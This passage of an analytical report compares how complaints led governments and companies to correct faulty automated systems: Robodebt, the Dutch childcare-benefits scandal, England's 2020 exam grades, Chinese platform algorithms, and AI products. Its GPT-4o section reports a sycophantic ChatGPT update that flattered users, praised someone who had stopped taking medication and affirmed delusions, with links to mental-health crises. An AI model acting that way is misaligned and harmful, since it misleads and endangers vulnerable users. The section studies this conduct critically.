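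On paper, these duties cover several of the steps at which complaints usually get lost. Riders and chatbot users have somewhere to complain and a right to an answer. But the complaint goes to the company that caused the problem, and the articles do not require the company to publish how many complaints it receives, what they concern or how many it upholds. Outsiders therefore cannot combine the complaints, and a company can settle each one separately without admitting that they share a cause. The registry's public entries are too general to fill this gap. A reader can learn from them that Meituan chooses the longest of four delivery-time estimates, but not whether this gives riders enough time.

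The same channels are also used for censorship. Users have the same right to report a chatbot for a forbidden answer about politics as for dangerous medical advice. If a company published only the total number of reports, nobody could tell how many concerned harm.

The rules on algorithms are aimed at internet companies and would have been little help against the health code. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also applies to state bodies, and it lets people ask for an explanation when an automated decision seriously affects them. But a traveller stopped at a station by a red code needs an answer within minutes, and she has to ask the authority that can send her into quarantine.

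Little is known about how often these complaints have led to a change in an algorithm. The visible changes have mostly followed official campaigns. In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies began a campaign against the misuse of algorithms, including those that control workers. TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024) reports that a month later Meituan promised to replace all fines for late deliveries with incentives by the end of 2025. tech360.tv's *Meituan to End Late Delivery Penalty Amid Regulatory Crackdown on Algorithm Misuse* (2024) describes the promise as a response to the regulators.

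In these campaigns, officials examined the algorithms of 25 platform companies in 2026, up from eight in 2025, according to Zhao Shitang, a senior Party official quoted in *China to enhance gig workers' welfare* (Wang, 2026). He said that problems such as unreasonable order assignment and opaque pricing had been "effectively addressed". But 景行 had published the supermarket courier's one-yuan payslip five days earlier, so his claim was at best premature.

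In April 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council told platforms to consult workers' representatives and submit their algorithms for review, according to Bloomberg's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026). The representatives come from the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which is controlled by the Party and is China's only legal union organisation. The federation held 68 meetings to hear workers' views. By 10 November, 18 large platforms with more than 25 million workers had signed agreements on their algorithms. The haulage app Huolala promised to lower its average commission to about 9%, and the delivery company SF agreed to give 30 days' notice of major changes that affect pay.

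State radio presents this as an example of complaints leading to corrections. In 中国之声's *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？* (2026), a rider from Shenyang named Zhang Di complains to his platform about fines for delays he could not control, and the platform now adds time automatically in more than 30 situations. His complaint may have helped, but *Renwu* had printed the same complaint in 2020. The union meetings seem to have usefully turned well-known grievances into written commitments, but there is less sign that they uncovered anything new. The agreements have also had little outside checking so far, and 赵 reports that a system to monitor whether companies keep them is still being developed.

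In October 2026 the labour ministry published a draft regulation that would place a stronger duty on companies. *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026) describes it as the first ministerial regulation on the rights of platform workers. Companies would have 48 hours to investigate and answer a worker who challenges pay, hours, a performance review or an account ban, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026). A person would have to review any decision with serious consequences, such as a ban.

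### Where the predictions hold and where they fail

In both cases the authorities tolerated exposure of the problem, punished organisers and changed the policy, which is roughly what one would expect from models of selective censorship and studies of deleted posts. The delivery case also fits the prediction that complaints about private systems survive censorship more easily than complaints about state systems, since a regulator could take credit for disciplining Meituan.

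The case fits less well with the prediction that complaints about very powerful companies are less safe. In 2020 Meituan's size made it a better target, because the government wanted to weaken the largest companies. A prediction based on a company's influence also needs to consider whether the government currently sees that influence as a threat.

The prediction about combining cases also needs correcting. *Renwu*, a state-owned magazine, collected dozens of cases and traced them to one cause, and the censors left its article up. They might well have also left up posts by riders who only compared their pay online, but the police did not let riders build their own organisation. The response seems to have depended on who brought the cases together and whether the same people could call a strike. *Renwu* had no members to organise into a protest.

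The Henan case is harder to reconcile with the idea that state systems are protected from criticism. The depositors were organising a protest about money, the riskiest kind of complaint, and officials had used a state system to stop them. Yet news of the red codes spread, and the city punished its own officials. One explanation is that the culprits were local, so the central government could side with the victims at little risk to itself. Another is that almost everybody carried a health code. A middle-class reader in Shanghai might never have met a delivery rider or put money in a Henan bank, but could easily imagine an official turning their code red to keep them out of a station.

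The White Paper protests fit the theory worst. They were collective and spread across cities, and some protesters denounced the country's leaders, so the theory correctly predicts arrests and censorship. It has more trouble explaining why the government made a major concession within days. Suppression usually keeps people with such grievances from joining together, but once they had, the government apparently found it safer to remove the cause of the protests as well as the organisers. For almost three years before the protests, people with unexplained red health codes had no such leverage.

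Neither case shows a private channel finding a faulty algorithm before the public did. The 2017 accident figures went to the police and the riders' complaints went to the platforms, but the rules changed only after a magazine published the two together. Private channels may still work sometimes, because if a ministry had found a bad formula through petitions and quietly repaired it, there would probably have been no news report. The government could provide better evidence by publishing how many challenges workers make under the new 48-hour rule, what faults they reveal and when those faults are repaired.

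## Why democracies took years to correct some automated systems and days to correct another

People in Australia and the Netherlands can publish complaints, sue the government and vote it out of office. Yet both countries kept harmful benefits systems running for years after the first public warnings. Britain dropped an exam-grading algorithm four days after students in England got their results.

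### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, compared the earnings people had declared with the figures their employers had given the tax office. An employer's figure often covered a whole year. If the amounts did not match and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered and recalculated the benefit.

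Suppose the woman with the debt letter earned $2,600 a fortnight for 11 fortnights, then nothing for the 15 fortnights she was on benefits. Suppose also that the full benefit is $550 a fortnight, and that she loses 50 cents of it for each dollar she earns above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Her income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | 11 × $2,600 / 26 = $1,100 |
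| The benefit she should have received | $550 | $550 − 0.5 × ($1,100 − $100) = $50 |
| Overpayment over 15 fortnights | $0 | 15 × $500 = $7,500 |

With the scheme's 10% penalty, the letter would demand $8,250 from someone who owed nothing.

The sum would have been right if she had earned $1,100 in all 26 fortnights, but few people on benefits had such steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data and summarised his results on Austaxpolicy, found that only about 5% of people who had earnings while on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. The figure for youth payments was below 3%.

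Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services had compared the same records for years, but its staff investigated only about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past years and left recipients to prove the figures wrong. Many no longer had their payslips, and the department had advised people on its website to keep them for only six months.

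The scheme also made it hard to complain. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. It also reported that the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

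### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

The table lists the main warnings. It draws on the Royal Commission's overview and on a summary of its full report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advise that averaging may not comply with it | The proposal goes to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 without mentioning averaging |
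| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, tells her superiors that the process misses information needed to calculate a debt | The full online system starts in September |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | The press reports many wrong debts, and welfare groups and the staff union write to the government | The department fixes some faults and suspends averaging until August for people who have not completed their reviews |
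| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging is not enough evidence of a debt | The department doesn't appeal, and keeps averaging |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, criticises the online system but accepts the calculation | Ministers cite the report as proof that the scheme is lawful |
| August 2018 | A law firm advises in a draft that averaging is unlawful | The Department of Social Services pays the firm but never gets a final version |
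| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors find no legal basis for the averaging in a court case | Officials take five months to ask for a further opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | On 19 November the minister announces that the department will stop raising debts this way |

Before the first pilot, the Department of Human Services had evidence that the method was inaccurate. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed.

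Public complaint exposed the fault quickly. The department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and within about three months newspapers and social media were full of reports of wrong debts. Apart from the partial suspension, averaging continued for another 34 months. In the earlier formula for the number of people harmed, h × (d + c), the time to correct the system (c) was about eleven times the time to detect the fault (d). Even instant detection would have shortened the harm by only about three months.

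### Why the warnings had so little effect

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several won because averaging could not show what they had actually earned. The department complied with each ruling but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people who received debt letters couldn't cite them.

Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, made the legal argument public in an article in April 2018. A tribunal ruling soon relied on it, and the article and the ruling led the Department of Social Services to ask a law firm for advice. The official who received the draft advice did not pass it on to the minister or the head of the department. The Royal Commission's summary suggests one reason was that the advice would have been awkward for the head, who had led the Department of Human Services when Robodebt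 began.

Officials had other reasons not to find out. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Before becoming prime minister, Tony Abbott said he wanted to tell public servants how to carry out his policies instead of relying on them to tell him. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond to the department, far more than the budget had assumed, but the department's head never received a written brief on the results. In 2017 the department hired the consultants PwC to help with the scheme's problems, but never took delivery of their critical report. Officials in the Chinese prefecture whose emails leaked also kept bad news from their superiors, so free elections alone do not remove the incentive to do so.

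The Ombudsman, who was supposed to be independent, opened an investigation in January 2017 and asked the Department of Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. On 23 February the department sent him a new opinion in favour of averaging as a "last resort" but left out the 2014 advice. He asked again and received both on 1 March, with the false explanation that the scheme's designers had changed their proposal to deal with the lawyers' concerns.

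The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. The commission reasoned that she feared censure for letting her department accept the scheme without written reasons for setting aside the 2014 advice. Her lawyers argued that she believed the proposal had changed and had very little time to check the reply. The commission rejected both arguments. But it did not refer her for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use what she had told the investigators and the other evidence was too weak.

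The commission also found that Mark Withnell, an official at the Department of Human Services, had misled Department of Social Services officials in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible for the proposal and later prime minister.

Deception only partly explains the Ombudsman's failure. By March 2017 he had the 2014 advice, and the Royal Commission thought the department's explanation for it made no sense. He still decided not to question the scheme's legality in his report. When he raised the issue again in a draft two years later, the Department of Human Services persuaded him to remove it. Complaints had prompted his inquiry, but he relied on the departments he was inspecting for most of his information and, in the end, relied on their view of the law.

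### Making an example of a critic

In early 2017 a woman wrote an opinion piece about her bad experience with a benefits debt. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, was then running a media campaign to defend Robodebt, and both his office and his department gave the press personal information about her. Her debt was not a Robodebt, but the Royal Commission, whose findings are reprinted on the blog North Coast Voices, found that releasing the information was part of a strategy to discourage criticism of the scheme.

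It had a visible effect. Tudge's media adviser, Rachelle Miller, told the commission that afterwards "there were less people speaking out in the media, which was the intention." A representative of the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare group, agreed that it deterred people who wanted to complain. The commission accepted that newspapers could have had other reasons for carrying fewer stories about Robodebt, but inferred that this was largely the cause. It relied on the judgement of two well-placed people, and nobody seems to have counted the stories or the complaints.

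Tudge told the commission that he was correcting the record. But his office asked for examples of legitimate debts, preferably large ones, and did not publicise cases where the department had made mistakes. The commission called his use of recipients' information an abuse of power, because many of the people he was discouraging from speaking out depended on his department for their income.

This was mild compared with the detention of delivery riders in China. Nobody went to prison, and senators questioned officials about the release within weeks, according to a *Guardian* report quoted by North Coast Voices. But the thought of her tax history or relationships appearing in a newspaper can be enough to keep a benefits claimant quiet.

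By February 2017 the departments had already received tribunal rulings, staff warnings and thousands of complaints, so they lost little information when the intimidation stopped people from talking to reporters. Unlike censorship that hides a fault from the government, the intimidation mainly reduced the pressure on the government, which was what the victims needed at that point.

### The claim that 99.2% of debts were correct

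In 2019 a later minister, Stuart Robert, said publicly that 99.2% of the debts were correct. In July he explained the figure by saying that the department had reviewed the cases and confirmed the debts, which was untrue. In September his explanation was that only 0.8% of the debts had been overturned on appeal.

According to the extracts from the Royal Commission's report, the commission could reach a figure as low as 0.8% only by counting debts that the tribunal had changed. The department's staff had revised about another 16% after internal reviews. Robert's figure also depended on counting every unchallenged debt as correct.

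Let e be the share of debts that are wrong, and a the share of wrong debts that end in a successful appeal. If the tribunal overturns only wrong debts, then

share of debts overturned = e × a.

If 0.8% of debts are overturned, then 0.8% of debts are wrong if every wrongly billed person appeals and wins (a = 1), but 40% are wrong if only one in fifty does (a = 0.02). Nobody knew a, but there was good reason to think it was small. Most recipients had no explanation of the sum that they could dispute, and harmed people complain at low and very unequal rates even about simpler things.

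Any one recipient's silence was no better evidence that a debt was right. Suppose an official thinks a particular debt is as likely to be right as wrong, and that 98% of wrong debts never end in a successful appeal. By the formula used earlier for a ruler who hears cheering, learning that this debt has not been overturned raises the probability that it is right only from 50% to 50.5%. The department could have found the real error rate by asking employers for the payslips behind a few hundred randomly chosen debts, as its staff used to do. Its 2014 analysis had been close to such a test.

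Robert told the commission that he personally strongly believed averaging led to wrong debts, but that ministers have to defend the government's programmes. The commission replied that this duty covers policies but not false statements of fact.

### How Robodebt ended

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated Ms Masterton's debt, hoping that a result of zero would end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The second applicant, Deanna Amato, had worked full-time for half the tax year and studied for the rest, but the system had averaged her wages over the whole year. After the Solicitor-General's advice, the government had no arguable defence. It settled with Amato in November, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

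Even after the Solicitor-General's advice, the department took eight weeks to end the practice. It received the advice on 24 September, gave it to the minister on 29 October and stopped on 19 November. Recipients began a class action the same day. After further advice that it was bound to lose part of that case, the government agreed in 2020 to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel $1.751 billion in debts. The refunds covered every debt based on averaging, so these sums include some debts that were partly owed.

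Redress continued in 2026. In June a court approved a further class-action settlement, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people would receive tax-free compensation that would not count as income when they claim benefits. Parliament passed the law for this in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

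Money could not undo all of the harm. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families saw the scheme as a factor. The department looked into individual deaths but did not review the scheme in response.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. During the 2010s it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded ruinous repayments from them. Many had a migrant background.

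From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to give each childcare benefit application a risk score. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but could not see why the model had selected a family. For several years the model also considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

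But the model only helped to decide whom officials checked. The size of the debts depended on how the authority and the courts read the law. Under their strict reading, a mother who received €9,000 in a year but could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the childcare bill would have had to repay the full benefit. A proportionate rule would have taken back only a small part. Officials who suspected intent or gross negligence could also refuse parents an affordable repayment plan. A special anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency. Families would still have faced this treatment if the model had been perfectly fair, although they would have been selected differently.

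Complaints came early. From 2014 a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, fought for parents who had lost their benefits because they used one such agency in Eindhoven. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote that the authority had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and also called for compensation. The authority did not follow Palmen's advice, and her memo became public only in 2020.

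The courts were part of the problem here. Parents had a right to appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Parents who lost looked as if they had been in the wrong all along, so for years their appeals strengthened the authority's position.

Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws finally forced the government to act by continuing to ask for documents when ministers gave incomplete answers. A junior minister resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary inquiry found an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament, officials and judges. The government resigned in January 2021.

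Compensation has been slow. The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many debts. By 2025, about 69,000 parents had applied and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. But many were still waiting for a decision on their full losses, which could include a home, a marriage or years of work. The authority had to reconstruct each family's history from old, incomplete files, often working with parents it had accused of lying.

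### The exam grades of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. In England the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in every subject. It knew that teachers tend to be generous, so it used an algorithm to keep the results in line with earlier years. For a large class it worked roughly like this:

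1. It took the grades that the school's students had received in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It adjusted them if the new students had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams.
3. It handed out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

If one in twenty of a school's chemistry students had usually failed, the student ranked last in a class of 20 might now fail, even if the teacher had predicted a C. The formula could not account for a class without a weak student, or for a brilliant student at a school that had never had one.

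The method was too unreliable for classes of five or fewer, so Ofqual used teachers' predictions for those classes and gave the predictions some weight in slightly larger ones. Small classes are more common in private schools, where the share of top grades (A or A*) rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on Thursday 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Students protested outside the education ministry over the weekend and told reporters about the university places they had lost. On Monday 17 August the government gave every student the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. Scotland had already made a similar reversal a week after its own results.

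Officials could already have known most of what the outcry revealed. In July a committee of members of parliament had warned that the system could be unfair to disadvantaged students, and Ofqual had tested its model on the previous year's results and knew that it would get many individual grades wrong. The protests worked mainly by putting pressure on officials, although individual stories also made the error rate easy to understand.

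The government corrected the grades quickly but not accurately. In 2019, 25.2% of A-level grades in England were an A or A*. The algorithm would have raised this to 27.6%, and the reversal raised it to 38.1%. Some universities had more students entitled to a place than they had room for, and asked some to wait a year. Grades did not return to roughly their old level until 2023, so students from different years competed for jobs with grades that meant different things. Like the students in Cameron and Gordon's example, people protested only against grades that were too low, and the government corrected only those.

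### Why Britain was faster

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | English exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm arrived | In weekly batches over several years | Family by family over many years | On one morning |
| Evidence the victims had | Old payslips, if they still had them | Receipts, and files the authority was slow to release | The teacher's grade, beside the algorithm's |
| How officials saw them | As people who might be cheating | As people who might be cheating | As students in an unlucky year |
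| What reversal meant for the government | Refunds, lost savings and an admission of unlawful conduct | The same, and a change in how the courts read the law | An embarrassing retreat, with most costs falling on others |
| From public warning to correction | 34 months | 26 months, from the Ombudsman's report to the new court ruling | 4 days |

The most obvious difference is that the harm came all at once. Hundreds of thousands of students had the same grievance on the same morning, and they could compare results with their classmates by lunchtime. Teachers, parents and members of parliament were ready to speak for them. Nobody had to gather scattered complaints. Ofqual had also announced the algorithm in advance, so nobody had to work out what was responsible.

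But timing cannot fully explain the difference. By January 2017 Robodebt's victims were also numerous and visible, and some were very articulate. Newspapers had picked up one another's cases and identified the formula. If visible harm to many people at once were enough to stop a system, Robodebt should have ended soon afterwards.

The victims' low standing probably mattered more. Australian ministers regularly mentioned honest overpayments alongside welfare fraud, although fraud made up only 0.1% of the debt raised in the previous financial year, according to a 2016 government brief. A voter who believes that people on benefits cheat will see an angry debtor as a sign that the system works. Dutch politicians had demanded tougher checks after a fraud by foreign gangs in 2013, which made accused parents look like more fraudsters. A complaint from these people therefore carried less weight than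 the same complaint would have from a student with a place at medical school.

Reversal was also much easier in Britain. The teachers' grades were already on file, so the government could replace the algorithm's grades without calculating new ones. The Australian government would have had to give up savings it had already budgeted for and explain how it had collected money without a legal right to it. Each month of delay increased the refunds it would owe, which gave officials more reason to avoid the question. A deadline also pushed Britain to act, because universities were filling their places that week, while Australian officials could always put off correcting a wrong debt until another review.

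Three cases are not enough to show how much each factor contributed, because they differ in nearly every respect. But they are evidence against the idea that governments correct a system once they know it is faulty. The Australian and Dutch officials would have had to act against themselves, whereas the regulators in the Chinese pollution experiment could act against someone else's factory.

### What courts, the press and elections achieved

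Defenders of democracy can reply that open institutions ended all three systems. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that Robodebt stopped only after the Federal Court's finding, and that the inquiry had been an election promise. Dutch reporters and members of parliament brought down a government. Courts in India and South Africa have also heard challenges to automated welfare systems.

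Two people on low incomes sued the Australian government and made it abandon a billion-dollar programme. The inquiry then obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, many of them senior officials who had to explain their emails in public. In 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate any of the six people the inquiry had referred to it. Complaints led the commission's inspector to review that decision, and the inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. The commission then had to reconsider, which led to the finding about the Ombudsman.

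Elections had more to do with who investigated the harm than with when it stopped. Australian voters returned the government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running, and removed it in 2022, more than two years after income averaging had ended. The new government had a political interest in exposing its rivals, which helps explain why there was an inquiry. In the Netherlands, Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats two months after his government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and he stayed on as prime minister.

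Courts were decisive in Australia, but only once somebody brought a case that the government could not end by cancelling one debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would make it easier to correct such a system. It asked the tribunal's successor to publish first-instance decisions on social security that raise important legal points. The tribunal had made such a ruling in March 2017, two and a half years before the minister gave up averaging. Had it published that ruling, anyone who received a debt letter afterwards could have quoted it in an appeal. The report also proposed a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman and a body to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has since acted on the recommendations about the Ombudsman.

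## Complaints against AI companies by users and employees

People who dislike a chatbot can cancel their subscription, and the company soon notices because it counts how many users return each day. It also has their conversations and ratings, so in principle it could find a fault before anyone complains. But the company alone decides what to look for in those records and what to publish, and it makes money when people use its product more.

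### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in most of the usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that these users were also more likely to come back every day.

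The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, behavior known as sycophancy. OpenAI did not require updates to pass a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

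Ratings had probably also helped to cause the fault. OpenAI trains a model by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Suppose that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the older measures and 0.6 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the total rewards are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

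flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The flattering answer wins once w is above 0.4. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI thinks several changes combined to produce the effect. A thumbs-up is a poor test for flattery because people enjoy being flattered.

Public posts worked better because readers could judge answers that ChatGPT had given to somebody else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of these posts. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them. Others tested it with deliberately bad ideas, such as opening a "soggy cereal cafe", which it said had potential.

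By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. The episode lasted five days. OpenAI was also watching its own usage data that weekend, so the public posts may not have been the only reason for the reversal. Reversal was also easy, since the older version was ready to use and OpenAI owed no refunds. Georgetown Law noted three months later that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its other fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them.

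### What the quick reversal missed

The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before.

An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. These private messages reached the company's leaders at once, but they came from delighted users and did not describe a fault. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but were not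 searching conversations for signs of mental distress.

The *New York Times* later found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, killed himself in April after discussing suicide with the chatbot, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. That month it released GPT-5, which was less inclined to agree with delusions, about five months after the emails, whereas it had corrected the obvious flattery within days.

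OpenAI had a way to find such harm without waiting for complaints. After GPT-5 came out, its safety team examined a statistical sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is like an agency checking a random sample of its decisions, and the company didn't need to wait until autumn to do it. The figure doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, because some would have been ill anyway. Outsiders could also have seen part of the pattern almost as it happened. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit forum which found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

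### Users who fought the correction

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many were furious, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from that week. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it, for example at work. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned users' private grief into a protest about their rights. Complaints about lost choice and appeals to rights did occur together in the posts, but this does not prove that one caused the other.

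The campaign continued into 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Users' most common reason for keeping GPT-4o was trust or a continuing relationship (37% of posts that gave a reason), and in 28% of those posts they said nothing else was equivalent. Only 2.3% of the posts with enough text to classify were mainly about alternatives. In Hirschman's terms, these users could leave easily but were too loyal to want to, so they complained.

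Users who threatened to leave pushed in the same direction. One user quoted in Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* wrote, "No 4o — no subscription for me." In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The goal in a linked memo was to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hirschman expected departing customers to alert a firm that its product was getting worse, but in this case the usage figures made a safer product look worse.

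Critics of GPT-4o saw users' attachment to the model as a symptom. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. The #keep4o community rejected this view as stigmatising and described the model as a "cognitive bridge" that makes technology more accessible. Some users had strong reasons to defend it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Wall Street Journal* (reprinted by To Vima) that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

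Both sides could be right, since the same warmth may save one person and mislead another. But people who felt that the model helped them could post every day, while those it harmed often could not complain, because they were still in the middle of a delusion or had died. The company heard about them mostly through relatives, lawyers and a support group that had gathered about 300 cases of delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. As with the English exam grades, the correction hurt some people, and they were easier to hear than the people it protected. The number of posts could not show whether GPT-4o did more harm than good. Finding out would have required comparing what happened to similar people who used different models.

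The campaign also fairly criticized OpenAI for removing a tool that people relied on, with almost no warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that users deserve several months to move to another model unless there is a risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, it gave two weeks' notice.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had improved its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is hard to interpret because the model was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. People briefed on the decision told the *Wall Street Journal* that officials had given another reason in internal meetings, which the announcement left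 out: the company found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. By then OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing, and the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed credit for the retirement.

### Three days at Meta

On 7 July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, with a feature that let people create pictures of any adult with a public Instagram account by typing the account's name. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) explains that Meta had switched the feature on by default for public accounts and did not notify the people in the pictures. Account owners who objected had to find the setting and opt out.

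Ordinary users, the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to Meta's Muse AI feature on Instagram, according to *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026). Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. It wrote in an update to its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (Meta, 2026), that the feature had "missed the mark".

Meta knew how its own feature worked, so it mainly learned from the outcry how strongly people would object. Anyone with a public account could understand the threat from a one-line description, so nobody had to discover a hidden pattern. Famous people were also at risk, and they had organisations with lawyers to speak for them. Meta could also remove one feature while keeping the image generator. In its update, Meta gave no figure for how many pictures of people users had already made and offered those people no remedy.

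### What employees know

Employees can see test results, usage figures and internal arguments that users never see. OpenAI employees objected to the April update before its release. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested how an earlier model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *New York Times* that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

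Employees had reason to be careful about criticizing their companies. Raji and colleagues describe how Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. Google disputed this account, saying that one of the researchers, Timnit Gebru, had resigned and that it had fired the other, Margaret Mitchell, for breaking its security rules.

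Contracts can stop employees from criticising a company even after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose company shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said that his shares had made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that the company had never actually taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. While the agreements were secret, outsiders could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for a lack of criticism.

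A month later, thirteen people, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, published an open letter asking AI companies for a right to warn the public. According to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, they said companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or regulatory breaches, but much of what worried these employees was legal.

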